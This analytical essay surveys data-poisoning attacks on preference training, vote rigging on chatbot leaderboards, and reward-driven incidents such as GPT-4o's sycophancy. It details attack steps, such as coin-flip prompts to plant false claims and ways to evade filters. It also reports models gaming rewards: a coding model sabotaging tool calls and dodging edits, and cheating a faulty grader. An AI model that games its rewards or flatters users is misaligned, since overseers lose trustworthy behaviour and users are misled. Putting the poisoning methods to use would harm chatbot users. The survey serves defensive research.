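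The method picks labels to keep the number of changes low, without considering whether anyone would sincerely give them. Since different sets of votes can produce the same reward, votes on one question can partly substitute for votes on another. An attacker who finds few sincere votes on the target question might therefore get some of the same effect by copying the minority's votes on related questions. Kusaka and colleagues did not test this.

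Nika and colleagues study a theoretical attack that is closer in form to amplification, since the attacker adds comparisons and leaves the existing ones alone. In their analysis, each added comparison moves the learned reward towards the region where the attacker's chosen behaviour is optimal. The number of comparisons the attacker needs depends partly on how well the existing data already agree with that behaviour. Prevalence has a similar effect in the herbal example, where the attacker needs one fewer copy for each sincere vote for the herbal answer.

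Nika and colleagues also find that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than RLHF does, and that this difference grows as the attacker's target gets further from the reference model. The finding that DPO is easier to poison, which seems to contradict this, comes from a different setting. Nika and colleagues study simplified models and an attacker who wants to control the whole pattern of behaviour, while the 0.5% figure comes from a backdoor that affects only triggered prompts. It isn't clear which method is more exposed to copied preferences.

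### Correct labels and altered images

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) tested another clean-label attack, in which every label is correct, on models that answer questions about images. In one task, Jian and Yang wanted a model to identify pictures of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. They altered the pixels in pictures of Biden too slightly for a person to notice. Each planted comparison contained one of these pictures, a question about who was in it, and a correct preference for the answer "Biden" over "Trump". They calculated the alterations so that training on these comparisons would push the model towards answering "Biden" for pictures of Trump.

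The attack succeeded up to 98% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned, in a task where the model learned to call a red traffic light green. Reversing the labels on unaltered pictures worked about as well (98.5% on the same task), but a reviewer could spot the reversed labels.

The most informative control replaced the hidden, calculated changes to the images with random noise and kept the same kind of correct comparisons. The success rate was between 0% and 2.5% in the three tasks. So the correct preferences did almost no harm by themselves, and the attack depended on the calculated changes. Jian and Yang needed access to the original model to calculate them.

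The study shows that a dataset can produce a badly distorted model even when every label passes a check. A sincere person could have given every label, but the result provides little evidence about amplification, because an amplifier's copies can affect the model only through the preference they express.

### Poisoning a chatbot with ordinary votes

Most of these attackers can edit a dataset, write the answers or alter the images. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, by Hillel and colleagues, can only submit prompts and vote on the answers, the same access someone amplifying a rare preference through a public chatbot would have.

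The attacker can vote for a false claim only if the model produces it, so the attacker's prompt asks the model to flip a coin. If the coin comes up heads, the model must reply that a wag is an animal from the African jungle. If it comes up tails, the model must reply that a wag is something else, such as a dog-walking app. The attacker upvotes the heads reply and downvotes the tails reply. In one version of the attack, the prompt also includes an ordinary question, such as "What is Wag?", to help the model associate the upvoted answer with that question. The developer later trains the model on these votes mixed with other users' votes.

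The coin flip keeps the odds of the false answer at around even. If the model almost never gives that answer, the attacker gets few chances to approve it, and if the model almost always gives it, training can do little to make it more frequent. The factor P(1 − P) in Shapira and colleagues' work on sycophancy reflects the same principle, since it is largest when P is one half. An attacker who amplifies a real preference may not need the coin flip, because ordinary questions will often produce suitable answers.

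Hillel and colleagues first measured the effect of the votes when the attacker could insert the false answers directly into the training data. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a short general-knowledge test fell slightly, from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

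The attack was weaker when the attacker used only prompts and votes. The attacker again poisoned 10% of the 2,000 examples, this time by planting about 200 votes. The model then picked the false statement on 51% of multiple-choice questions in one set-up and 65% in another, up from 5% before the attack.

Adding clean data gave little protection. With 1,000 poisoned examples and 2,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded 85% of the time. With 10,000 clean examples, it still succeeded 73% of the time, although the poison rate had fallen from 33% to 9%.

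This makes sense because the clean examples came from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, and presumably none of them concerned wags, so adding more of them added no honest votes on the attacker's question. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how many copies an amplifier would need on a question where the majority votes too.

The planted claims are false, and no sincere user has a view about the habits of a made-up animal. The researchers also planted fake financial news, such as a one-day fall of 9% in the American stock market, and insecure computer code. The code is less clear-cut, because a user who doesn't notice a security hole may honestly approve of a program that runs. But the experiment included no such users, and sincere people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared sentences by flipping a coin. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred ordinary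 votes can change a small model, but it didn't test whether those votes could pass as authentic.

Hillel and colleagues tested only two factual prompts, four headlines and one kind of code vulnerability, and most of their results came from a single model. They also point out that companies may already have filters that would stop the attack.

### When a model learns a preference but rarely acts on it

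A poisoned model can rank the attacker's preferred answers higher without often producing them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies poisoned datasets designed to tempt developers by improving a model's test scores. In those experiments, models learned to imitate the poisoned answers directly, and the attack worked on 82–100% of new prompts at poison rates of 2–10%. The researchers then tried DPO.

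The planted preference pairs used prompts about AI. In each pair, the preferred answer expressed a negative opinion of AI, even when the user hadn't asked for an opinion, and the rejected answer gave similar information without it. These pairs made up 10% of the training data. After training, one model assigned a higher probability to the negative answer than to the neutral one on 98.7% of the planted pairs, up from 6.5%. A second model went from 1.3% to 99.6%. But when the models wrote their own answers to new prompts about AI, the first model's answers were negative only 30% of the time and the second's 7%, both up from 1%.

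One reason may be that DPO only compares the two answers in each pair. A model can fit a pair by making the neutral answer less likely. The freed probability can go to any other answer, and most other answers don't criticise AI. The model may also have partly memorised the planted pairs. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the high figures come from training prompts and the low ones from new prompts. Wu, Hong and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

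This may be the DPO experiment most relevant to copied preferences. It used a subject instead of an artificial trigger, and a sincere person could have given much of the feedback, although the researchers built the pairs. Many people have a low opinion of AI, and some would prefer an answer that shares it, though probably fewer want criticism they didn't ask for. The poor result is a reason to doubt estimates based only on how a model ranks two answers. The vote-only figures of 51% and 65% for wags also come from tests in which the model chose between two options.

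### Rigged votes on chatbot comparison sites

Votes on public comparison sites are easier to study, because they determine a ranking directly and researchers can rerun the calculation. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) tested a two-step attack on an offline copy of Chatbot Arena. The models are anonymous, so the attacker first works out which one wrote each answer, which the researchers could do with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker then always votes for the favoured model, or against a rival. About a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

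*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, by Min and colleagues, describes how an attacker can raise a model's ranking even though any one model appears in only about 1% of contests. The site fits all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also change the favoured model's position, for instance by lowering a close rival's rating. By using these contests too, the attacker needs only hundreds of votes.

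That is well under 0.1% of the site's votes, far below the poison rates in most of the training experiments. So small a share is enough because adjacent models in the ranking often have nearly equal ratings, like the 51–49 split discussed earlier. The gap is much larger for a preference held by 5% of people.

Each planted vote could have come from a sincere user, since real users sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer. But the attacker would vote for the favoured model even if its answer were terrible, so the votes don't copy anyone's taste. Someone amplifying real preferences would vote for a style or opinion, whichever model produced it.

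### The missing experiment

No known experiment has tested amplification directly by duplicating comparisons from real annotators who hold a minority view, retraining a model and measuring how its answers change. Such a test looks feasible with datasets that record which annotator gave each rating, such as PRISM. Researchers could pick out a group with a consistent minority view and copy its members' feedback at several rates. They could then compare the results with those from the same number of reversed labels and from copies of randomly chosen annotators' feedback.

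*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* provides the closest evidence from real annotations. It dropped the annotators whose ratings were most inconsistent, which changed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. So changing whose feedback counts can alter many labels even if nobody invents a preference. But the people removed were inconsistent and did not necessarily share a minority view, and changing labels does not necessarily change the model trained on them.

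The closest result on the model side is the one from Siththaranjan and colleagues described earlier. Adding sincere helpfulness votes from real annotators made a reward model much more likely to favour harmful answers, though nobody had duplicated those votes.

The table sets out how far each poisoning result applies to copies of sincere preferences.

| Study | What the attacker did, and the result | Could the feedback be sincere? | What carries over to copies |
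|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reversed 5% of labels; 73.1% of answers became longer | Mostly yes | Believable votes on near-ties can change style; copies would need about twice the number |
| Wu and colleagues | Reversed labels; nearly 100% success at 0.3% in the best case | Often for recommendations, seldom for safety | Concentrating on comparisons close to the target |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Added 1–4.6%; reward models favoured the planted mentions 80–95% of the time | The opinions yes, the unprompted mentions rarely | Small additions can change a reward model, and optimisation enlarges the effect |
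| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Reversed 0.5% of labels with a trigger; without one, 25% of chosen labels matched 50% at random | No, with the trigger | Narrow aims are probably cheaper; the selection trick probably fails |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Poisoned two stages; near 100% success at 0.5% plus up to 1% under DPO | No | The model's starting behaviour matters |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Cut the number of reversals by 8–30% on the larger datasets | Only by chance | Votes on related questions may partly replace votes on the target |
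| Nika and colleagues | Added comparisons, in theory only | Not required | Existing support reduces the number needed |
| Jian and Yang | Altered images in 2% of the data; up to 98% success | Yes, every label | Very little, since the same kind of labels with random noise had almost no effect |
| Hillel and colleagues | Voted as ordinary users; success rose from 5% to 51% and 65% at a 10% poison rate | No for facts and news, possibly for code | The access and rough amount of data, on questions where nobody else votes |
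| Wu, Hong and colleagues | Added 10% of pairs critical of AI; only 30% and 7% of new answers were critical | Often yes | A warning that learned rankings may not appear in the model's answers |
| Huang and colleagues; Min and colleagues | Cast hundreds to about a thousand votes; changed a simulated ranking | Yes, taken one at a time | Close contests are cheap to reverse; no evidence on training |

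## How a narrow reward spreads in deployed chatbots

Experiments on small models leave open whether a reward from a narrow source can change a chatbot that millions of people use. Two accidents at OpenAI and a planned experiment at Meta provide evidence on this question. In all three cases the company chose the reward and nobody was attacking the model, so the cases show what happens after a narrow signal enters training, but not how easily an outsider could put one there.

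### A reward for one personality

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that when the company checked for verbal tics, it found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The habit grew much stronger with GPT-5.4, and the company traced it to a personality called Nerdy.

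ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) before each conversation. The prompt for one personality, Nerdy, described a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

The prompt only partly explained this, and training explained more of it. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used its own reward signal, not one derived from users' votes, to encourage the Nerdy style. An audit compared outputs for the same task with and without the two creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets the signal tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

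The company applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions of the words grew during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Goblins were still much rarer outside Nerdy. If mentions double everywhere, for example, a rate of 100 per 1,000 replies rises to 200, while a rate of one per 1,000 rises to two. But the smaller change reaches many more people, because 97.5% of responses came from outside Nerdy. The formula for the trained model's answers also predicts roughly equal relative growth if a reward for goblins applies to every prompt. The effect probably spread because a single set of parameters produces all the personalities, so a change that makes "goblin" more likely in one can make it more likely in the others.

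Growth was much less even in the released product. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default. They fell under Efficient and Professional, perhaps because the instructions for those two left little room for metaphors. The training samples are therefore good evidence that the habit spread, but a poor guide to how often a particular user would see it.

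### How reused outputs kept the habit going

Developers often train new models on text that earlier models wrote. If a reward makes a model mention goblins more often, and the developer uses some of that model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, the next round of training begins with a model that already tends to mention them. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

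OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. In Codex, its coding product, OpenAI had to add an instruction telling GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant.

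If a developer trains its next model on a chatbot's answers, the effect of planted votes could persist even after the developer deletes the votes and the accounts that cast them. The next model would also start out expressing the amplified preference more often, so a second campaign would need fewer planted votes.

However, the 2.5% is Nerdy's share of ChatGPT's traffic, not a poison rate, and Nerdy's share of training could have been quite different. The reward also acted directly on the model's outputs during training, whereas an amplifier must first win enough votes to change a reward model. OpenAI attributes the spread of the habit to Nerdy training, but it has not published a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward.

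### When a habit stays where the model learned it

Rewards don't always spread this far. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated why some spread further than others. They fine-tuned two small open models to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. They then tested the 120 resulting models under other prompts.

Their explanation is that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions, influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training in a context close to the default changes something all contexts share, while training under a distinctive prompt mostly changes behaviour under that prompt. To test this, they measured how far each training prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved them, the less the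 behaviour tended to spread, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under others. When the training prompt was Playful Mentor, which is much like Nerdy in tone, the mentions were mostly limited to that prompt, and the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with it than without it.

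That makes the spread from Nerdy more puzzling, but another of Zhao and colleagues' tests may explain it. They taught a model to mention goblins first with no system prompt and then under a distinctive system prompt. The average gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Earlier goblin training also made sycophancy that the model learned later spread more widely. ChatGPT's models had a similar history if reused outputs had already put goblins into their general training data.

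The researchers taught the goblin habit by fine-tuning on examples, but reinforcement learning may also spread habits more readily than that method. In a separate test, they used reinforcement learning on coding problems with a faulty grader. A model trained under a programmer prompt learned to cheat the grader in 49.8% of its answers, and it cheated in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

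Zhao and colleagues confined the goblin habit by penalising any change that training made to the model's behaviour under the default prompt. With "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1% without reducing them under the training prompt. The penalty works when the developer knows that a behaviour belongs in one context. A supplement seller's accounts would probably use the chatbot's default settings, as many ordinary users do. The seller's votes would then enter training in the context from which habits spread most easily, and a penalty on changes to default behaviour would also block what the developer wants to learn from everyone else there.

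### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' votes did play a part in OpenAI's earlier accident. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

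When a developer combines several rewards, which answer scores highest depends on their relative weights. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 1 higher on the signal from votes. If the primary signal has a weight of 1, the frank answer wins when the votes have a weight below 0.5, and the flattering answer wins when their weight is above 0.5. Even if the flattering answer leads only slightly, strong optimisation can make the model flatter users routinely. This can happen without any user changing an opinion or voting more often.

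An amplifier can't set these weights, but can benefit when a company changes them. Planted votes with no visible effect at a low weight could start to matter after an update that nobody outside the company knows about. The other signals can defeat the attack. If the primary reward penalises bad medical advice heavily enough, even a large majority of votes for the herbal answer won't make it the model's usual reply.

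Before launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs votes, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they use the product. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users in these tests preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to validate people. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it relied on the favourable results and released the version.

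Testing a chatbot on a random sample of real users is a weak check on a reward made from user votes, because the test and the votes measure much the same thing. Users who reward flattery in training will probably reward it in the test as well. The test might work better against an amplified rare preference, since few people in the sample would hold it. But a change confined to questions about colds would barely affect the average result.

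By the Sunday after the release, complaints and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

It is less certain how much of the flattery came from the votes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams examining the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious. In what it called an early assessment, it said that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself. The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in a post about the last couple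 of updates, so the added votes can't account for all of the flattery.

The GPT-4o update is also a poor match for the attack because a taste for flattery isn't rare. OpenAI gave more influence to something many people like in the moment, and sincere voters were enough to cause the damage. Someone amplifying a rare preference has to make a small group look large, and the update provides no estimate of how many accounts that would take.

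### What Meta learned from hearts

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of user feedback much better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to users' heart reactions. They trained the reward model for hearts on a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. It took up to ten turns of the conversation as input and estimated the probability that the latest reply would get a heart.

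The researchers used that estimate as a third reward, alongside helpfulness and safety, which had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then gave each version of the chatbot to real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
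| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score is the average from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. The safety figures come from a set of test prompts.

The chatbot received 28% more hearts, with the increase especially marked in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Only about one message in 1,000 had received a heart before, so the increase amounts to roughly 280 more hearts per million replies. Everyone who used that version got the new tone, including the great majority who never left a heart.

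The two versions trained on hearts also said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends well, and Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. With the heaviest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

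Presumably nobody left a heart because they wanted the chatbot to end conversations early. Similarly, the goblins came from a reward that the company meant for playfulness. In both cases, the model learned a feature that happened to accompany what the reward was supposed to encourage. An amplifier would face the same problem. Copying votes for herbal answers might also teach the model the folksy tone those answers usually have, and that tone could spread to topics where nobody mentioned herbs.

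The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the data with a safety classifier barely helped. Yet the reward model predicted the chatbot's popularity very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using it, together with other checks, to decide which models to release. If planted hearts biased such a reward model, they could influence both the chatbot's training and the decision to release it.

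If a thousand planted hearts all got into a dataset of this size, they would make up 1% of the positive examples. Their share could be much larger on a subject that attracts few hearts. The experiment can't show whether that would be enough to change the answers, because the researchers varied the weight on all the hearts together and never varied the number from any one group.

### How companies notice

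Close monitoring can catch some of these side effects. Jackson and colleagues describe two in Cursor's coding model, which trains on users' responses. At first the company discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. The model learned to make broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The company discovered the second problem by monitoring the model, which was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

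Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live feedback makes such tricks easier to spot, because people trying to get work done will not put up with them. This assumes that the feedback comes from those people, but an amplifier's accounts would look like satisfied users. OpenAI could track the goblins because the word is rare and easy to count, but a gradual rise in herbal advice for colds would be much harder to pick out from millions of ordinary health conversations.

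## Why filters cannot separate copied preferences from sincere ones

A developer who suspects planted votes cannot filter them out when sincere voters could have produced the same data. In one case, 1,188 real people judge the herbal answer and 238 of them, about 20%, sincerely prefer it. In another, 1,000 real people judge it, only 50 of them prefer it, and an attacker's 188 accounts vote exactly as those 50 do. In both cases the developer receives 1,188 records, 238 of which favour the herbal answer.

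A filter is a rule for deciding which records to keep. If the rule uses only the records, and the records follow the same statistical distribution in the attacked and honest worlds, the filter behaves the same way in both. Removing 188 herbal votes restores the true share of 5% in the attacked world, but in the honest world it deletes the votes of 188 real people and lowers the estimate from the true 20% to 5%. A filter that keeps every vote gives the correct share in the honest world but overstates it in the attacked world. An estimate between the two doesn't help much, because the true shares are 15 percentage points apart and any single estimate is at least 7.5 points off in one of the worlds.

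The imitation doesn't have to be perfect for this to matter. Suppose the filter judges one account at a time, and let δ be the total variation distance between copied accounts and sincere minority accounts. This is the largest gap, over all possible patterns of behaviour, between how often copies show the pattern and how often sincere accounts do. It is 0 if the two kinds of account behave identically and 1 if their behaviour never overlaps. Then

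share of sincere accounts removed ≥ share of copies removed − δ

If δ is 0.1, a filter that catches 90% of the copies must also remove at least 80% of the sincere minority. If δ is 0.9, a filter could in principle catch 90% of the copies without removing anyone else. How well a filter can work therefore depends heavily on how much each record contains. A year of one person's votes on hundreds of subjects is much harder to fake than a single thumbs-up, which anyone can copy.

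Detecting backdoors in image classifiers poses a similar problem. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to classify it as a cat. Hats already appeared in the dataset, though rarely, so a detector that flagged them would also flag unaltered pictures. An attacker could even use a trigger that nobody had planted, because adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball.

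Khaddaj and colleagues support the claim with examples, not a formal proof of impossibility. But the argument is, if anything, stronger for preferences, because a copied vote need not be altered at all, while pasting a hat onto a cat still alters the picture.

Their solution is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes the model's output the most. That assumption would be risky with preferences. They point out that one more picture of a rare dog breed also improves a model quickly. As the herbal example showed, votes for a rare preference are unusually influential too, so a search for influential examples would find sincere rare preferences along with copied ones.

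### Information that can break the tie

The argument fails if the developer knows something that differs between the two worlds, most usefully the preference's true prevalence. A developer who knew it was 5% could give the 238 herbal votes a combined weight of 50 and get the right total without identifying any copies.

Pollsters already make this kind of comparison. In December 2023, an online poll that anyone could choose to join found that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center reported that very few people of any age agreed in surveys based on random sampling, and UnHerd reports Pew's figure for adults under 30 as about 3%. The Nation (2024) mentions another opt-in survey in which 12% of adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost nobody has one, so pollsters could tell that this figure was wrong without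 a second survey.

The false answers in these polls came largely from people who rush through surveys to collect rewards and aren't imitating anyone. Comparison with a random sample would expose copied preferences just as well, since it doesn't depend on why the answers are wrong. But hardly anyone runs random-sample surveys on whether people want herbal advice for a cough, and such a survey would need to cover the chatbot's own users, who may differ from the general public. According to Pew, a rare attitude is one warning sign of bogus answers in a poll, so opt-in polls are least reliable on the preferences an amplifier would choose.

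Links between accounts can also help distinguish copied preferences from sincere ones. If the 188 accounts share three payment cards, or judged the same obscure answers in the same order, they probably belong to one operator. This is evidence about who voted, not what they prefer, so a company that runs a chatbot may have it, but a developer who downloads a shared dataset usually doesn't. Identity checks can use this evidence, though it can mislead, since students in one building may share an internet address.

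Filtering by timing has a similar weakness. If 188 new accounts all vote for the herbal answer on one night, a developer has good reason to look at them. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking at when annotators work and how long they take, as well as at their labels. But an attacker can spread the votes over several months, which takes longer but doesn't require better imitation. Sincere people also sometimes arrive all at once, for instance after a newspaper runs a story about a cold remedy.

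Finally, copied answers may vary less than sincere ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes an annotator who saw the same exchange of greetings three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. When annotators in the PluriHarms dataset rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. A developer could therefore ask the same question twice and look for groups of accounts whose answers change suspiciously little.

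This check is useful against a careless operator, but a careful one can use published figures like these to decide how much random variation to add. Dropping the most consistent accounts would also probably make the remaining ratings more permissive, because the more consistent annotators in PluriHarms tended to rate prompts as more harmful (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65).

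### What common filters do to a copied vote

Outlier removal treats votes that fit badly with the rest as errors. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) includes one such method, trimmed maximum likelihood, which drops a fixed share of the comparisons and fits the reward only to those it predicts best. If a developer applies it to the herbal question alone and drops 16% of the 1,188 votes, the best fit comes from dropping 190 herbal votes. That leaves 48 herbal votes out of 998, or 4.8%, which is almost exactly right in the attacked world but far too low in the honest one.

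The same trimming helps the attacker once the copies form a majority. After 1,112 copies, there are 1,162 votes for the herbal answer and 950 for the medicine. The medicine votes now fit badly, so trimming 16% of the data removes 338 of them, all from real people, and raises the herbal share from 55% to about 66%.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) also models bad labels as outliers and lists "personal bias" among their causes. It proves that its method can find the outliers and recover the true reward if, among other conditions, the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. Neither a sincere minority nor a steady attack meets that condition, because both grow in proportion to the dataset. If 5% of people hold a view, doubling the number of voters doubles the number who hold it.

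Developers can also filter by agreement with the majority. They can keep only the majority label on a single pair, and they can drop the annotators who disagree with the majority most across many pairs. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes measuring each annotator's deviation from the majority as one way to decide whom to remove.

Majority labels sharply reduce even an honest minority's influence. If each pair gets four votes and 20% of voters prefer the herbal answer, that answer wins at least three votes only about 2.7% of the time. The attacker's copies lose influence in the same way unless the attacker concentrates them on a few pairs. If the copies outnumber the honest annotators on those pairs, the filter treats the honest annotators as the outliers.

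A majority filter removes copies while they make up less than half of the votes, when, under the strong optimisation described earlier, they have little visible effect on the chatbot's answers. Once the copies pass half and start to change the answers, the filter keeps them.

Reliability scores rate annotators on all their work instead of one vote. MACE, a widely used method, assumes that every item has a true answer. It estimates how likely each annotator is to give that answer rather than fall back on a pattern of their own, such as always clicking "no". CrowdTruth, another common method, scores annotators by how well they agree with each other and adjusts for ambiguous items. Under either method, someone who sincerely prefers herbal advice will tend to get a low score on questions about colds, and an accurate copy of that person will get the same score.

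Copies can even raise the minority's scores. Before the attack, a herbal voter agrees with 49 of the other 999 voters, or about 5%. After 188 copies are added, that voter agrees with 237 of 1,187, or 20%, while a medicine voter's agreement with the others falls from 95% to 80%. As the attack grew, an agreement-based score would therefore make the herbal voters look less suspicious.

Deduplication, which removes repeated records, cannot separate copied votes from honest ones because honest votes repeat too. Of the 1,188 votes on the herbal question, 950 are identical except for the account that cast them. If the developer ignores the accounts and keeps one record of each kind, one vote remains for each answer. This gives the herbal answer a tie, which would otherwise have taken 900 copies. Wu and colleagues found many identical outcomes in the safety dataset they poisoned, because its comparisons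 used a limited set of prompts and responses.

A more careful developer could look for accounts with identical voting histories. If the histories are long enough, this would catch an operator who pastes one person's history into 188 accounts. But ten two-way questions allow only 1,024 possible histories, so among 1,188 people some must match by coincidence. An attacker can also avoid exact duplicates by writing new prompts or having a language model reword old ones.

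Model judges are language models that assess whether an example looks suitable for training. They can detect gibberish, dangerous instructions and answers that don't address the question. A vote for an ordinary answer about herbal tea has none of these faults. If the developer asks the judge whether the preference is reasonable, the judge may reject the vote, but it will also reject sincere votes for the same answer. The judge's assessment of cold remedies then replaces the users' opinions, which the developer was collecting votes to learn.

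### How filters have performed in tests

Wu and colleagues' own test is the most relevant, because they ran filters on poisoned preference data. One filter looks for statistical anomalies, and another removes the comparisons that a trained model predicts worst. They gave the second filter the number of labels the attacker had reversed and let it remove 1.5 times that many comparisons. They also tested ALIBI, which limits the influence of each label by randomising labels and then correcting statistically for the added noise.

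When the attacker reversed 0.3% of the labels in the language-model safety data, none of the three methods had a significant effect, and the attack still succeeded nearly every time. ALIBI did better on product recommendations, where the attacker poisoned 10% of the data. It reduced the success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks that promoted a product and about 40% for those that demoted one.

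Wu and colleagues made the promotion attacks as hard as they could by choosing the outcomes that a clean reward model ranked lowest. Even so, votes for these outcomes didn't stand out, probably because the attacker reversed labels on many similar comparisons at once, so the false labels agreed with one another locally. Copies of a real preference would fit in at least as well. However, Wu and colleagues ran the language-model experiment only once.

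In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested filters on data that users might contribute to train a model. They mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset. In the poisoned examples, someone asked for a question on a topic, such as matrices, and the answer was a mathematics question. The attack aimed to make the trained model reveal questions that other users had contributed.

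The researchers tested ten filters: three anomaly detectors, each applied to the instructions alone, the responses alone and both together, and one language-model judge. They set the detectors to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the true share of poison, which a real developer wouldn't know. Five of the ten filters found no poisoned examples. The best filter, a detector called CVDD applied to responses, caught 39% of the poisoned examples (its recall), and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect filter, was 0.378. The judge's F1 score was 0.024.

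These examples contained no votes and were meant to extract data, so the figures don't measure how well a filter would detect copied preferences. Detection was easier here in one way, because requests for a question are unusual in a set of mathematics problems, whereas a copied vote can have exactly the same text as an honest one. But the detectors saw only text, and a company that runs a chatbot could also use account links and timing.

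People don't reliably catch poisoned data either. For *META-SIFT* (2022), Zeng, Pan and colleagues recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies to inspect images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small pictures. Three experts inspected each of 16 sets of 1,000 images, and each set had 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack. The experts caught about 92% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only the labels, but less than 14% when it altered the pictures and left the labels intact, which is close to what random guessing would achieve.

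The experts also flagged 9% of the clean images. At those rates, in a set of 900 clean images and 100 poisoned ones with intact labels, they would flag about 82 clean images and at most 14 poisoned ones.

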